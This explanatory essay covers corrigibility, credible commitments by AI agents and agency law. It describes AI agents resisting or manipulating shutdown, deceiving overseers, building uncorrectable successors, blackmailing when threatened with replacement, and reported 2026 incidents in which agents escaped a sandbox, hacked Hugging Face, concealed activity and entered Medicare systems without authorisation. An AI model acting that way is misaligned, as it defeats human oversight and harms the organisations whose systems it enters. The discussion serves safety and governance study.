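# Correctable AI agents and commitments made by the people and institutions behind them

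## Why does an AI that can be overridden struggle to make promises?

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for somebody with some freedom in how it does them. It may compare offers, negotiate a price, place an order, or write and run code, usually with a large language model at its core. Much of this work involves outsiders, who often have to spend money or take a risk before the agent's side has done its part, relying on a promise that it will. Safety researchers want the people in charge of an agent to keep the ability to stop it, retrain it or reverse its decisions, because nobody can yet guarantee that it will pursue the goals its makers intended. An outsider who knows this has a reason to doubt the agent's promises, because someone else can make the agent break them.

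The *principal* of an AI agent is the person or organisation that it acts for and that may instruct or correct it. An agent can have several principals at once. The *developer* trains the model and can change it. The *operator* deploys it for a purpose and can stop it or give it new instructions. The *counterparty* is the outsider who must decide whether to rely on a promise. *Override power* is the ability to stop or reverse an action, with or without the right to do so. A manager who has the password to a purchasing system and can cancel an order has override power over it, even if a court would later call the cancellation a breach of contract.

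### What correctability asks of an AI

An AI is *correctable*, or *corrigible* in the technical literature, if it lets its authorised principals stop, modify or override it and does not work against them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard account. It starts with an agent that maximises a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. Such an agent will usually score higher if it keeps pursuing the same goal, so by default it has a reason to keep people from switching it off or giving it a different one. It has this reason even if it works out that its programmers meant to give it another goal, because the correction would lead to a lower score under its current utility function.

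Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, and they set at least four requirements. The agent must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and preferably help them do so. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds new agents, and those agents must be corrigible too.

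To get a problem small enough for mathematics, they replaced correction in general with a shutdown button. The agent takes an action, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts once more. The task is to write a utility function that meets five conditions:

1. If the programmers press the button, the agent shuts down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
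4. The agent builds sub-agents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its ordinary goal.

Suppose the ordinary goal is worth 10 points to the agent and shutting down is worth 2. The agent may then benefit from sacrificing a point to make the programmers less likely to press the shutdown button, for instance by misleading them. If shutting down is worth 50, the agent has a reason to get itself shut down, possibly by behaving badly on purpose. Soares and colleagues proved that both incentives arise in their model. In the simplest case, they could remove them by making the agent value the outcome equally whether or not the button was pressed, but they knew of no utility function that met all five conditions.

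A decade later, Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposed meeting them by giving the agent five separate goals in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding actions that close off later options, and doing the task. The goals are weighted so that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss of deference. This guarantee is exact within a formal model, but for a system that has learned the goals imperfectly it weakens to a bound on the chance of failure. Nayebi also proves that correctability and benefit to the human are independent, so an agent can accept every correction and still do harm on average, or resist shutdown and still do good on average. Benefit here means benefit to the human whom the agent serves, and the model does not include counterparties.

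### What makes a promise credible

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines making a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is either impossible or significantly costly. A *credible commitment* is a promise or threat that others have good reason to expect its maker to carry out, even when breaking it would benefit the maker at that moment. That last condition matters most, because a seller doesn't need a commitment from a buyer who will want to pay anyway.

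*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) distinguishes soft commitment devices from hard ones. Soft devices change what an actor gains from each option, for example by adding a penalty for non-compliance. Hard devices remove an option, as when an invader burns his boats so that his army cannot retreat. Ordinary commerce relies on devices so familiar that people rarely notice them, such as state-backed money, credit cards and consumer protection law. Each addresses some way a buyer or seller might let the other down.

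Better information does not solve a commitment problem. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Both players know everything relevant and talking changes nothing, yet they end up worse off than if they had both cooperated. It would help if one of them could bind himself to cooperate if and only if the other does.

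### The factory and the supplier

Suppose a factory uses an AI agent to order custom parts. The factory is the operator, its managers can override the agent, and the supplier is the counterparty. The agent agrees to a price of 60. The supplier must spend 40 to make the parts before it is paid, and it does so because it trusts the agent's word. The parts are worth 90 to the factory but only 10, as scrap, to anyone else.

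If the factory pays as agreed, the supplier gains 60 − 40 = 20 and the factory gains 90 − 60 = 30. But once the parts exist, the managers can override the agent and offer 10. The supplier has already spent its 40, and a scrap dealer would pay no more than 10, so it can do no better than accept. The supplier then ends up with 10 − 40 = −30 and the factory with 90 − 10 = 80.

| Outcome | Supplier | Factory |
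| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier refuses the order | 0 | 0 |
| Factory keeps the deal | 20 | 30 |
| Managers override the agent and pay 10 | −30 | 80 |

Assume for now that the managers face no court penalty, lost customers or damaged reputation for this. Game theorists solve such a sequence by backward induction. They work out what the person making the last decision will choose, then treat that choice as known when they analyze the decision before it. Here the managers decide last, and they override the agent because that leaves the factory with 80, while keeping the deal leaves it with 30. The supplier expects this, so it refuses the deal and gets 0 rather than accepting and losing 30. Both sides end up with nothing, although the order would have created a gain of 50 for them to share.

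The agent's honesty does not affect this result. Suppose the agent would always pay 60 if the choice were its own. The payoffs and the reasoning stay the same, because the agent does not make the last choice.

The supplier doesn't have to be certain of an override to refuse the deal. If it puts the probability at *p*, its expected profit is 20(1 − *p*) − 30*p* = 20 − 50*p*, which is negative when *p* exceeds 0.4. So a supplier who thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that the managers will keep the deal still refuses. A price of about 65 would persuade that supplier to accept if its estimate didn't change. But a higher price also gives the managers more to save by overriding, so the supplier has reason to raise its estimate of *p*. A supplier who is certain of an override will refuse at any price.

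The managers may also have reasons other than greed to override the agent. It may have ordered the wrong part, or a fault may have made it buy ten times the intended quantity. Override power exists to stop orders like these, but the supplier still loses its 30. Outsiders can struggle to tell the correction of a real error from a broken promise, and managers who simply want cheaper parts can claim to be correcting an error. The developer adds further doubt because it can retrain or suspend the model, and the supplier may never have dealt with the developer.

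An agent determined to pay might try to get around the managers. It could hide from them that the supplier would settle for 10, transfer the money before the override it expects, or set up a second program, with no off switch, that releases 60 on delivery. Correctability rules out all three, since they amount to deceiving a principal, forestalling a correction, and building a successor that does not obey shutdown. In Nayebi's ordering, paying the supplier would be part of the ordinary task, and deference would always take priority over it. The most a correctable agent can honestly tell the supplier is that it will pay 60 unless somebody stops it.

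If nobody could override the agent, the supplier would accept, the agent would get the order, and the factory would earn 30 instead of 0. The factory loses the deal because it can override its agent.

### Wei Dai's question

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, asked whether correctability is incompatible with better cooperation through AI. One hope for advanced AI is that AI systems might cooperate more successfully than people do because they can be more transparent. Dai worried that correctability takes this advantage away. If humans ultimately control the resources and can override any commitment an AI makes, then an AI can trust another AI no more than it trusts that AI's user or operator.

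Suppose the factory's supplier also uses an AI, and this selling agent can read the buying agent's code. It finds an honest program with an off switch. The selling agent can learn everything about the program this way, but it can't learn what the managers will do, and the money depends on that.

It is unclear how transparent AI agents would be to each other even without human override. Hammond and colleagues note that agents able to read each other's code could in theory establish trust and reach better outcomes, but that the idea has no practical applications yet. The essay *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* is more doubtful. Early writers on AI safety often pictured elegant minds that could inspect one another, but current systems come out of large-scale training and may stay as opaque to each other as human brains are. They might even do worse than humans, who share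 an evolutionary history and have adapted to living with each other. Dai's question therefore matters most if researchers largely solve the problem of opacity, because human override would then be the main remaining reason for one AI to distrust another.

One reply is that the AI doesn't have to make the promise itself, because a human who has found some way to bind himself can make it and leave the work to a correctable AI.

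### "April 15, 2040"

A short story named after the usual deadline for US income tax returns shows an AI giving up correctability to close a deal. A taxpayer asks his AI assistant about this year's return. In past years the assistant found clever ways to lower the bill, but this time it reports that evasion may no longer be possible. The tax authority cannot keep up with AI-assisted fraud, even with AI auditors, and has offered taxpayers an agreement. Taxpayers would promise to stop cheating, and in return the authority would not prosecute past fraud and Congress would keep tax rates reasonable. The agreement takes effect if 90 per cent of the taxpayers in each bracket sign. If it fails, the assistant expects the government to run out of revenue and collapse.

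The taxpayer looks for a way out. He asks to be among the 10 per cent who do not sign. The assistant will try, but it puts his chances at one in ten, because the assistants negotiate under a protocol that gives the cleverer ones no advantage. He then suggests signing and cheating anyway. The assistant explains that to sign, it must commit never to break the agreement, even on his orders, and that its signature will contain an airtight proof of that commitment. He also can't let it sign and then do his taxes with a different assistant, because it must attach a signed copy of this year's return to the agreement. After failing to get a private discount, he tells it to sign.

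Dai thought the story illustrated his point that even an AI that starts out correctable has to stop being correctable to make this kind of agreement. Others who discussed the story looked for milder arrangements, such as escrow or a rule that every human party must consent to an override.

The exchange about the second assistant deserves more attention than the proof. The assistant's commitment binds only the assistant, so the taxpayer could have escaped it by going elsewhere. The attached return prevents that by committing the taxpayer himself, at least for this year. So even in a story where an AI can prove that it will disobey its user, the proof alone does not give the tax authority what it needs. The story also doesn't explain how such a proof would work, and nothing about current AI suggests that anybody could produce one.

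### Why people want binding AI and fear it

The case for letting AI systems commit themselves goes well beyond orders for parts. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI that credibly commits to erase private information after using it, a promise people and organisations cannot make because they cannot forget at will. AI agents might also carry out commitments with conditions too complicated for an ordinary contract. The stakes are higher between states. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* cites a standard view in international relations that wars are hard to avoid indefinitely, mainly because states cannot reliably commit to peace even when they would prefer it. Meanwhile, they pay for arms races and for monitoring one another.

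The same ability makes threats more effective. Ransomware criminals, who lock up a victim's data and demand money, earn more if they can credibly promise to restore the data after payment. Hammond and colleagues expect AI-controlled weapons to make the problem more serious, since an attacker could make credible threats conditional on elaborate demands. They call commitment ability "dual-use" for this reason and doubt that anyone can fully separate the good uses from the bad.

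A commitment that nobody can take back may also turn out to be a mistake. During the Cold War the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", an automated system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had disabled the country's leaders. Making retaliation certain was supposed to deter an attack, but it also left little chance to call off a launch once something had triggered the system. Keeping a human override only partly solves this problem. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. Its operators had one minute to override it and chose to trust the system.

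Hammond and colleagues want humans to stay in the loop in high-stakes settings, but they also note that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene. This gives people who need to be believed a reason to hand the decision to a machine and give up the means of stopping it. The factory would gain 30 by doing so on every order that the supplier would otherwise refuse.

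## What changes when the people behind the AI make the promise?

The factory's managers could also win the supplier's trust by binding themselves and keeping the off switch. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, gave roughly this answer to Wei Dai. He thought Dai's worry combined two separable problems, how to make binding agreements and how to delegate to an AI. If people have any way to bind themselves, someone who is already bound can delegate the work to a correctable AI.

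### The separation argument

Christiano's reply, the *separation argument*, takes only a few lines. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Some mechanism gives a person good reason to keep a promise, even at a moment when breaking it would otherwise pay.
2. That person can get the promised thing done by instructing an AI.
3. A correctable AI carries out the instruction, and doesn't resist if the person changes it.
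4. So an outsider can rely on the promise, although the AI has promised nothing and its principal could stop it at any time.

In the parts example, the managers gain 50 by overriding their agent, because they pay the supplier 10 instead of the agreed 60. The *override cost* is whatever they lose by going back on the deal, for example through court damages or other suppliers refusing to deal with them. If it exceeds 50, the managers do better by keeping the deal, so a supplier who reasons backwards from their last move can accept the order. The managers still have the password, and the agent's program is unchanged.

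Christiano's conception of correctability makes the third step easier than it would be for Soares and colleagues, who began with an agent that has its own goal and tried to make it tolerate a shutdown button. Christiano imagines an AI that acts on its overseer's present preferences, and overseers nearly always prefer to stay in control. Such an AI turns off because the overseer wants it off, and it pays the supplier because the managers, who would lose more by refusing, want the supplier paid. He expects AI systems to learn this fairly easily, since they don't need a detailed model of a person to predict that someone who presses the button wants the machine to stop. He grants that such learned behaviour may not be reliable.

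The argument shows only that if something can bind the managers, a company or a government, a correctable AI need not undermine the commitment. Dai wanted AI to enable agreements that people can't reach now, but a bound human with an obedient assistant can reach only the agreements that bound humans could already reach, perhaps faster and more cheaply. Christiano treats whether AI could also help people bind themselves as a separate question. He has often pictured an AI that enforces a treaty and answers to a judiciary, though somebody would have to set up the judiciary.

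### Promises that only one system can keep

Christiano's argument works best when the principal can stop the AI and still keep the promise, as in the parts order. If the managers find a fault in the agent on the morning the payment is due, they can switch it off and have a clerk send the 60. They could also use last year's software, or leave the money with a bank in advance. The supplier doesn't care how the payment is made. Most promises between firms are like this, because they are for money, goods, or work that anyone competent can do.

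Some promises depend on one AI running continuously and unchanged. Suppose two neighbouring power companies agree that if one's network fails, the other's AI will disconnect some of its own customers within a fifth of a second, before the failure spreads. No engineer is fast enough to do this instead. If one company suspends its AI for a day to investigate odd behaviour, its neighbour is unprotected that day, however sincere the company is. Round-the-clock enforcement has the same weakness. An AI might watch a fishing zone by satellite and suspend the licence of any boat that exceeds its quota. Human inspectors could take over while the operator repairs the AI, but they would miss more violations, and the boats' owners would know that.

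Promises to keep secrets are harder still. Suppose two firms want to find out whether their product plans clash, but neither will show its plans to the other's staff. An AI run by one of them reads both sets and reports only yes or no. The other firm is relying on a promise that no person will learn what the AI has read. A person can't take over the job without breaking that promise. Correcting the AI could also break it, because a developer who wants to know why the AI is misbehaving may have to examine records that contain the secret.

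Automatic retaliation causes a different problem. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* mentions the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out his steering wheel has bound himself, so the other driver must swerve or crash. A driver who hands the wheel to a correctable AI hasn't bound himself, because he can still order it to swerve at the last second, and his opponent knows that he will want to. A state that threatens to strike back has a similar problem, since retaliating may gain it nothing once it has been attacked. Few mechanisms would punish a government for not retaliating, so the separation argument fails at its first step, before it gets to the AI.

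Principals can sometimes pay to replace a promise about a particular AI with one they can keep even if they stop that AI. The power company could keep a second system ready and promise that one or the other will respond, which leaves it free to stop either. This fails if both systems run on the same model and that model is at fault. The company could also promise to pay a sum for every hour without protection. That would suit a neighbour who is mainly worried about the cost of a blackout, but not one whose network supplies a hospital.

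A promise to keep "this AI" running unaltered is hard even to write down. *How to Count AIs*, an article on legal liability for AI agents, points out that a single agent is often an ensemble of instances based on several models, and that AIs can copy, split and merge. The parties would have to agree in advance whether an agent is still the AI the counterparty agreed to rely on if the developer replaces one of its models with a safer version, a question that doesn't arise in the parts order.

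### Correcting the AI and breaking the promise

In describing this worry, Dai treats an override as a broken commitment. Overrides often do break commitments, but some corrections don't, and a principal can also break a promise without correcting the AI.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a correction of the first kind. In July 2026, after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test, OpenAI quarantined the weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior) of the research model most responsible. It also delayed training runs for its most advanced systems. The model was for internal use only, so customers weren't depending on it. The company reports that the incident did not affect customer data or the functioning and availability of its products.

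The factory's managers could also break the promise without correcting their agent. Suppose they empty the account before the agent sends the payment order for 60 on the agreed day. The agent has done everything it said it would, but the supplier can only sell the parts for 10 as scrap and still loses 30. Similarly, the taxpayer in "April 15, 2040" proposed letting one assistant sign the agreement and then using another to cheat.

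This second case supports Christiano's view. A supplier that insisted on an agent with no off switch would still need some leverage over the people who control the account, and with that leverage it would have little reason to care about the switch. Removing the switch would also leave the factory unprotected against an agent that orders ten times too many parts.

With AI-specific promises, correcting the AI can also break the promise. When the power company suspends its AI to investigate odd behaviour, it makes its own network safer but leaves its neighbour exposed. Even if the company is fully bound and acting in good faith, it has to choose between correcting the AI and keeping its promise.

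### O'Keefe's two firms

Dai imagined an AI that would keep its word unless humans stopped it. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who worked at OpenAI and was writing in a personal capacity, worried that AI agents might get round agreements humans had made. He argued that companies and states act only through their agents, so an agreement between them is worth little if one side can't show that its agents will carry out orders to comply. It is worth even less if that side can't stop its agents from working against the terms that cost it money.

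In his example, X and Y are the two leading firms in the race to build *AGI* (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. They consider sharing the profits if both adopt minimum safety measures, so that neither has to neglect safety to get there first. X worries that Y will build an agent to maximise the value of Y's shares. That agent could create a second agent that secretly earns money and sends cheques directly to Y's shareholders. The money would never pass through Y, so X would struggle to claim its part even if it found out. X also worries that Y's agent would corrupt the legal process, making even a good claim too expensive to win. O'Keefe concludes that the deal is unlikely to happen.

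Y's directors need not have ordered any of this, so the example casts doubt on the step in which the AI carries out the bound person's instruction. It also casts doubt on whether Christiano's two problems separate cleanly. X was counting on a court to bind Y, and the agent running Y's business is weakening that court. A principal can therefore become less bound after signing because of what its AI does.

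O'Keefe's remedy is *law-following AI*. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, later developed the idea at length: agents that are loyal to their principals but refuse to take actions that break the law. For the two firms, he proposes that they agree on these terms:

- Every sufficiently advanced agent that either firm trains, uses, deploys or benefits from will be law-following.
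- Each firm may have the other's agents and their development inspected by a neutral third party, who must keep what it learns confidential.
- Both firms will instruct their agents to assume that the agreement binds the agents too. O'Keefe adds this because ordinary contract and agency law may not say so.
- Both will generally cause all their agents to give full effect to the agreement.
- If the firms end up on opposite sides of a legal proceeding, neither may use AI to its advantage unless the other has free and equal access to the same technology.
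- Where a term is ambiguous, the reading that constrains the agents and their principals more will prevail.

The clause on legal proceedings guards against one firm developing AI lawyers far better than any the other can hire. The clause on benefiting from agents covers the cheques, because Y could otherwise say that the second agent wasn't its own. O'Keefe expects the result to be imperfect but to give each firm much more assurance than it would have without law-following agents.

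The proposal depends mostly on the inspection. An inspector would have to predict, from a model and its training history, how the model will behave under untested pressures. *Treaty-Following AI*, which applies the proposal to states, cites reasons for caution. In tests, leading AI agents that faced replacement or a change in their goals turned to blackmail or leaked sensitive information, often despite direct commands not to.

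The same article explains why this problem could be worse with AI agents than with human staff. A government that tells its officials to break a treaty in secret has to worry that some will refuse or go to the press, and it can expect many to fear sanctions, prosecution or the end of their careers. It has much less to worry about with an AI agent that is loyal to its principal and indifferent to the law. *Treaty-Following AI* also cites research in which people behaved more dishonestly when they delegated tasks to AI agents, partly because they could prompt the agent to cheat without spelling it out. In that research, machine agents also went along with requests to cheat far more often than human agents did. Other states know this, so if they catch an agent breaking the treaty and can't easily tell whether somebody ordered it to, they may assume the worst. A state that intends to comply then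 struggles to prove it, unless it can guarantee how its agents will behave. States would still have other reasons to keep treaties, such as the fear that the other side will stop complying as well.

### How correctability can support a promise

A counterparty who has read O'Keefe will want Y to have *more* control over its agents. Being able to see what its share-maximising agent is doing, stop it and retrain it lets Y keep its word if it means to. But if the agent hides its activities from Y, no penalty on Y will be enough, because Y isn't deciding what the agent does.

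X needs the agent to meet requirements close to those that Soares and colleagues set for a correctable one. The agent must not deceive the people in charge of it, and any agents it builds must be correctable too. A hidden second agent that posts cheques to shareholders would violate both requirements. Safety researchers and counterparties want the same thing here, and the off switch that made the supplier nervous becomes part of the evidence that Y can deliver.

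However, correctability makes Y's promise only as good as Y's intentions. If Y's directors want the cheques to go out, a correctable agent will send them. O'Keefe therefore wants agents to obey both the law and their principals. For the same reason, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that before governments give AI agents official power, they should verify that the agents will obey the law even when instructed not to.

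Whether an agent can refuse orders and still be correctable depends on what its principal has promised. If Y has promised not to hide profits, an agent that refuses to hide them keeps the promise by doing nothing, and Y can still shut it down or retrain it. But if Y has promised to pay X every quarter and now orders its agent to stop paying, the agent could keep the promise only by disobeying, and a correctable agent would stop. Law-following agents can therefore remain correctable while holding their principals to promises of restraint, but not while holding them to promises to act. Even for restraint, the protection lasts only as long as Y leaves the agent's training alone, so X still depends on the inspections and on some penalty that deters Y from retraining the agent.

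A promise of restraint covers every agent a firm runs, so a single agent can break it. If the factory's purchasing agent fails to pay, a manager can notice and pay by hand, but nobody can undo an agent's entry into a computer system that the firm had promised to stay out of. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 agents and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the promise during the life of a contract. If the agents fail independently, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. The firm is therefore more likely than not to break its promise, although each agent is 99.9 per cent reliable. If the agents influence one another, a breach may be less likely for the same individual failure rate, but it will involve more agents.

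### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 showed that a leading developer could lack this control over its own agents.

In July OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses. These models had fewer safeguards than its public products. The agents escaped a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face* reports, citing investigations by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, that about 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind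 it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says "no human directed" the agents' dangerous actions. Its records of the agents' reasoning show that one agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised, but the intrusion continued. This matters for law-following AI because an agent can recognise a rule and break it anyway.

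OpenAI could probably have stopped the agents much earlier if the right people had understood what was happening. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's technical report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI's corrections appear to have worked once it understood the problem, but its power to override the agents was of little use before then.

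The Australian incident took longer to come to light. In June an experimental OpenAI model had to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the company's statement, in which OpenAI says its models should answer such questions from published statistics. This model instead accessed non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate figures. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

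Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, and on 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email the following afternoon. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its public statement later that month listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. For almost three months, the Australian government did not know what the agent had done, and the first account it received needed correcting.

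OpenAI apologised, saying "We did not intend for this activity to occur" in a statement carried by Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company's response was "not good enough". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports his promise that OpenAI would in future notify affected parties immediately, and that it was reviewing its agents' test activity back to November 2025. Kwon said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had informed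 more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents in which its agents had done things that nobody intended. Anthropic, a rival developer whose agents have also broken into other organisations' websites, told the same inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government sites.

These incidents are weaker evidence about ordinary commerce than they may seem, because the models were experimental and at least some of their usual safeguards were off. A firm that has made an important promise can give the work to an agent that it has tested for longer and watches more closely. Jacobs (2026) reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that some security researchers blame human error for the July breach, pointing to a badly configured test environment. If they are right, better engineering could prevent many such incidents. But a developer's promise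 to keep its agents out of other people's systems also covers its experimental agents, which seem to be the ones it controls least.

The people affected turned to the company for a remedy. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent". He asked OpenAI to publish full records of what the agents had done and to provide $100 million of computing power for work on defences. In September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit group, sued OpenAI. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes its argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". The group wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from entering other organisations' computer systems without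 permission. OpenAI's spokesman said the company had taken a series of actions after a serious incident but called the suit "completely without merit". If the group won, the order would bind OpenAI, which would have to make its agents comply.

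## Who is legally bound by an AI agent's deal, and can they back out?

If the factory's managers override their purchasing agent and refuse to pay, the supplier would probably sue the factory. It can't sue the agent, because a computer program owns nothing and cannot owe a debt. But perhaps nobody at the factory read the terms before the agent agreed to them. Whether the factory is bound anyway, and what backing out would cost it, depends mostly on commercial law much older than AI. The details vary by country, but American law illustrates the main ideas.

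### How a program's message becomes a company's contract

Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Under this act, programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or read the terms. An electronic message binds a company if it was the company's act, and the other side may prove this in any manner, for example by showing how a password system worked. In the parts order, the reasoning runs:

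1. The managers set up the agent, connect it to the company's purchasing account and leave it to place orders.
2. The agent orders parts at a price of 60 and the supplier accepts.
3. The supplier shows from the account records that the order came from the factory's system.
4. The factory therefore has a contract at 60, although no manager saw the price.

If a thief had stolen the password, the factory could dispute the third step and argue that the order wasn't its act. A fault in its own agent is a weaker excuse, because the factory chose to run the program. Ordinary contract law still applies, including the rules on mistakes. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law proposed a more specific rule in its 2024 model law on automated contracting. Under that rule, the other party could not rely on an automated action if it knew or should have known that the program's user could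 not reasonably have expected the action. The rule might release the factory from an order for ten times its usual quantity, but probably not from an order at a slightly high price.

### Why software is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person or organisation that can change a principal's legal position by acting for it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) is the standard summary of the American rules. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and courts often follow its summaries although they are not statutes. The Restatement's definition requires the principal and the agent to agree that the agent will act for the principal and under its control, and a program cannot give that agreement.

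In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents in this legal sense. He quotes the institute's commentary, which classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". But he notes that the commentary limits this classification to the present, cites only one article in support, and omits earlier scholars who disagreed. Kolt uses agency law to identify problems, such as an AI agent knowing things its user doesn't, but does not examine how courts should apply that law to software.

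Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, warn against applying agency law directly to AI agents. The law disciplines people partly through penalties. A human agent who exceeds his authority may lose his pay or become liable for the deal himself, but these penalties don't deter a program. Engineers can, however, make a program report to its principal, which a person can always avoid doing. Desai and Riedl would therefore use agency law to identify harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look to engineering for many of the solutions.

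Some scholars think the analogy to agency law fits better than this. Matthew Scherer, whom Kolt quotes, argues that agency law already allows for agents who use discretion and even disobey instructions. Others have suggested that the case for applying it is stronger the more autonomous the program is. Simon Chesterman takes nearly the opposite view, that agency law stops being useful just when an AI becomes hardest to control, because a principal is not liable when an agent exceeds its authority.

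Chesterman's objection matters because calling the software an agent could leave the supplier worse off. Suppose the factory's managers set the program a limit of 50, and a fault makes it agree to 60. If the program is a tool, the order is the factory's own act, and the factory is responsible for the breach of its limit. If it is an agent, the factory can argue that the program exceeded its authority, which the supplier then has to answer.

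Agency law still applies to the people who run the software. The purchasing manager who sets up the AI is a legal agent of the factory. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, believe that most organisations already have unapproved AI agents in use. If a clerk connects an unapproved AI agent to the supplier's website, the supplier will need to know whether the clerk had authority to buy anything.

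### What the principal allowed and what the counterparty could believe

An agent has *actual authority* if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to it, that the principal wants it to act as it does. The principal need not spell out every step. Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who tells an assistant that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for the most expensive courier, although another would have charged $75. The boss gave no budget and the document was urgent, so the assistant probably had authority to spend the $150. The test depends on what the agent reasonably believed, so it is awkward to apply to software. A court would find it easier to ask what the managers had permitted the program to do.

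*Apparent authority* protects outsiders who reasonably believe that the agent has authority, as long as that belief comes from something the principal said or did. The agent's own claim to have authority is not enough. Suppose the factory has emailed its suppliers that an automated purchasing system will now place its orders. A supplier that doesn't know about the limit of 50 can reasonably accept an order at 60. It could not reasonably do so if the managers had told it about the limit.

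The law doesn't leave outsiders to bear this risk because, as Desai and Riedl explain, nobody could safely deal with an agent if principals could keep the profitable deals and disown the others. Principals would then lose the benefit of having agents at all. Under the American Law Institute's rules, someone who carelessly lets others believe he has an agent may also be liable to a person who relied on that belief, even if he said nothing to encourage it.

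A human agent who hides the principal's existence or name normally becomes a party to the contract and may have to pay. This gives the outsider someone to sue and the agent a reason to disclose the principal. Software cannot pay, so a supplier approached by an AI should find out whom it is acting for before starting work.

### Air Canada's chatbot and Quoine's trades

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that a customer could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it also linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out refunds after travel. Moffatt bought tickets and travelled, and the airline refused the refund. Air Canada then suggested to the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

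In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. But it is a small-claims tribunal, and its decisions do not bind other courts. It based the award on negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so it did not have to decide whether a chatbot can make a contract. The case would help a supplier who had bought steel because the factory's agent wrongly told it that an order was coming. That supplier might recover the money it lost by relying on the statement, but not its expected profit.

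*Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, concerned contracts made entirely by software. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine cut its system off from outside market prices. The exchange's software then automatically closed out some customers' positions by buying ether for them from B2C2 at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2's programmer had set 10 bitcoin as a fallback price for times when market data were too thin. Quoine's staff noticed the trades the next day and reversed them.

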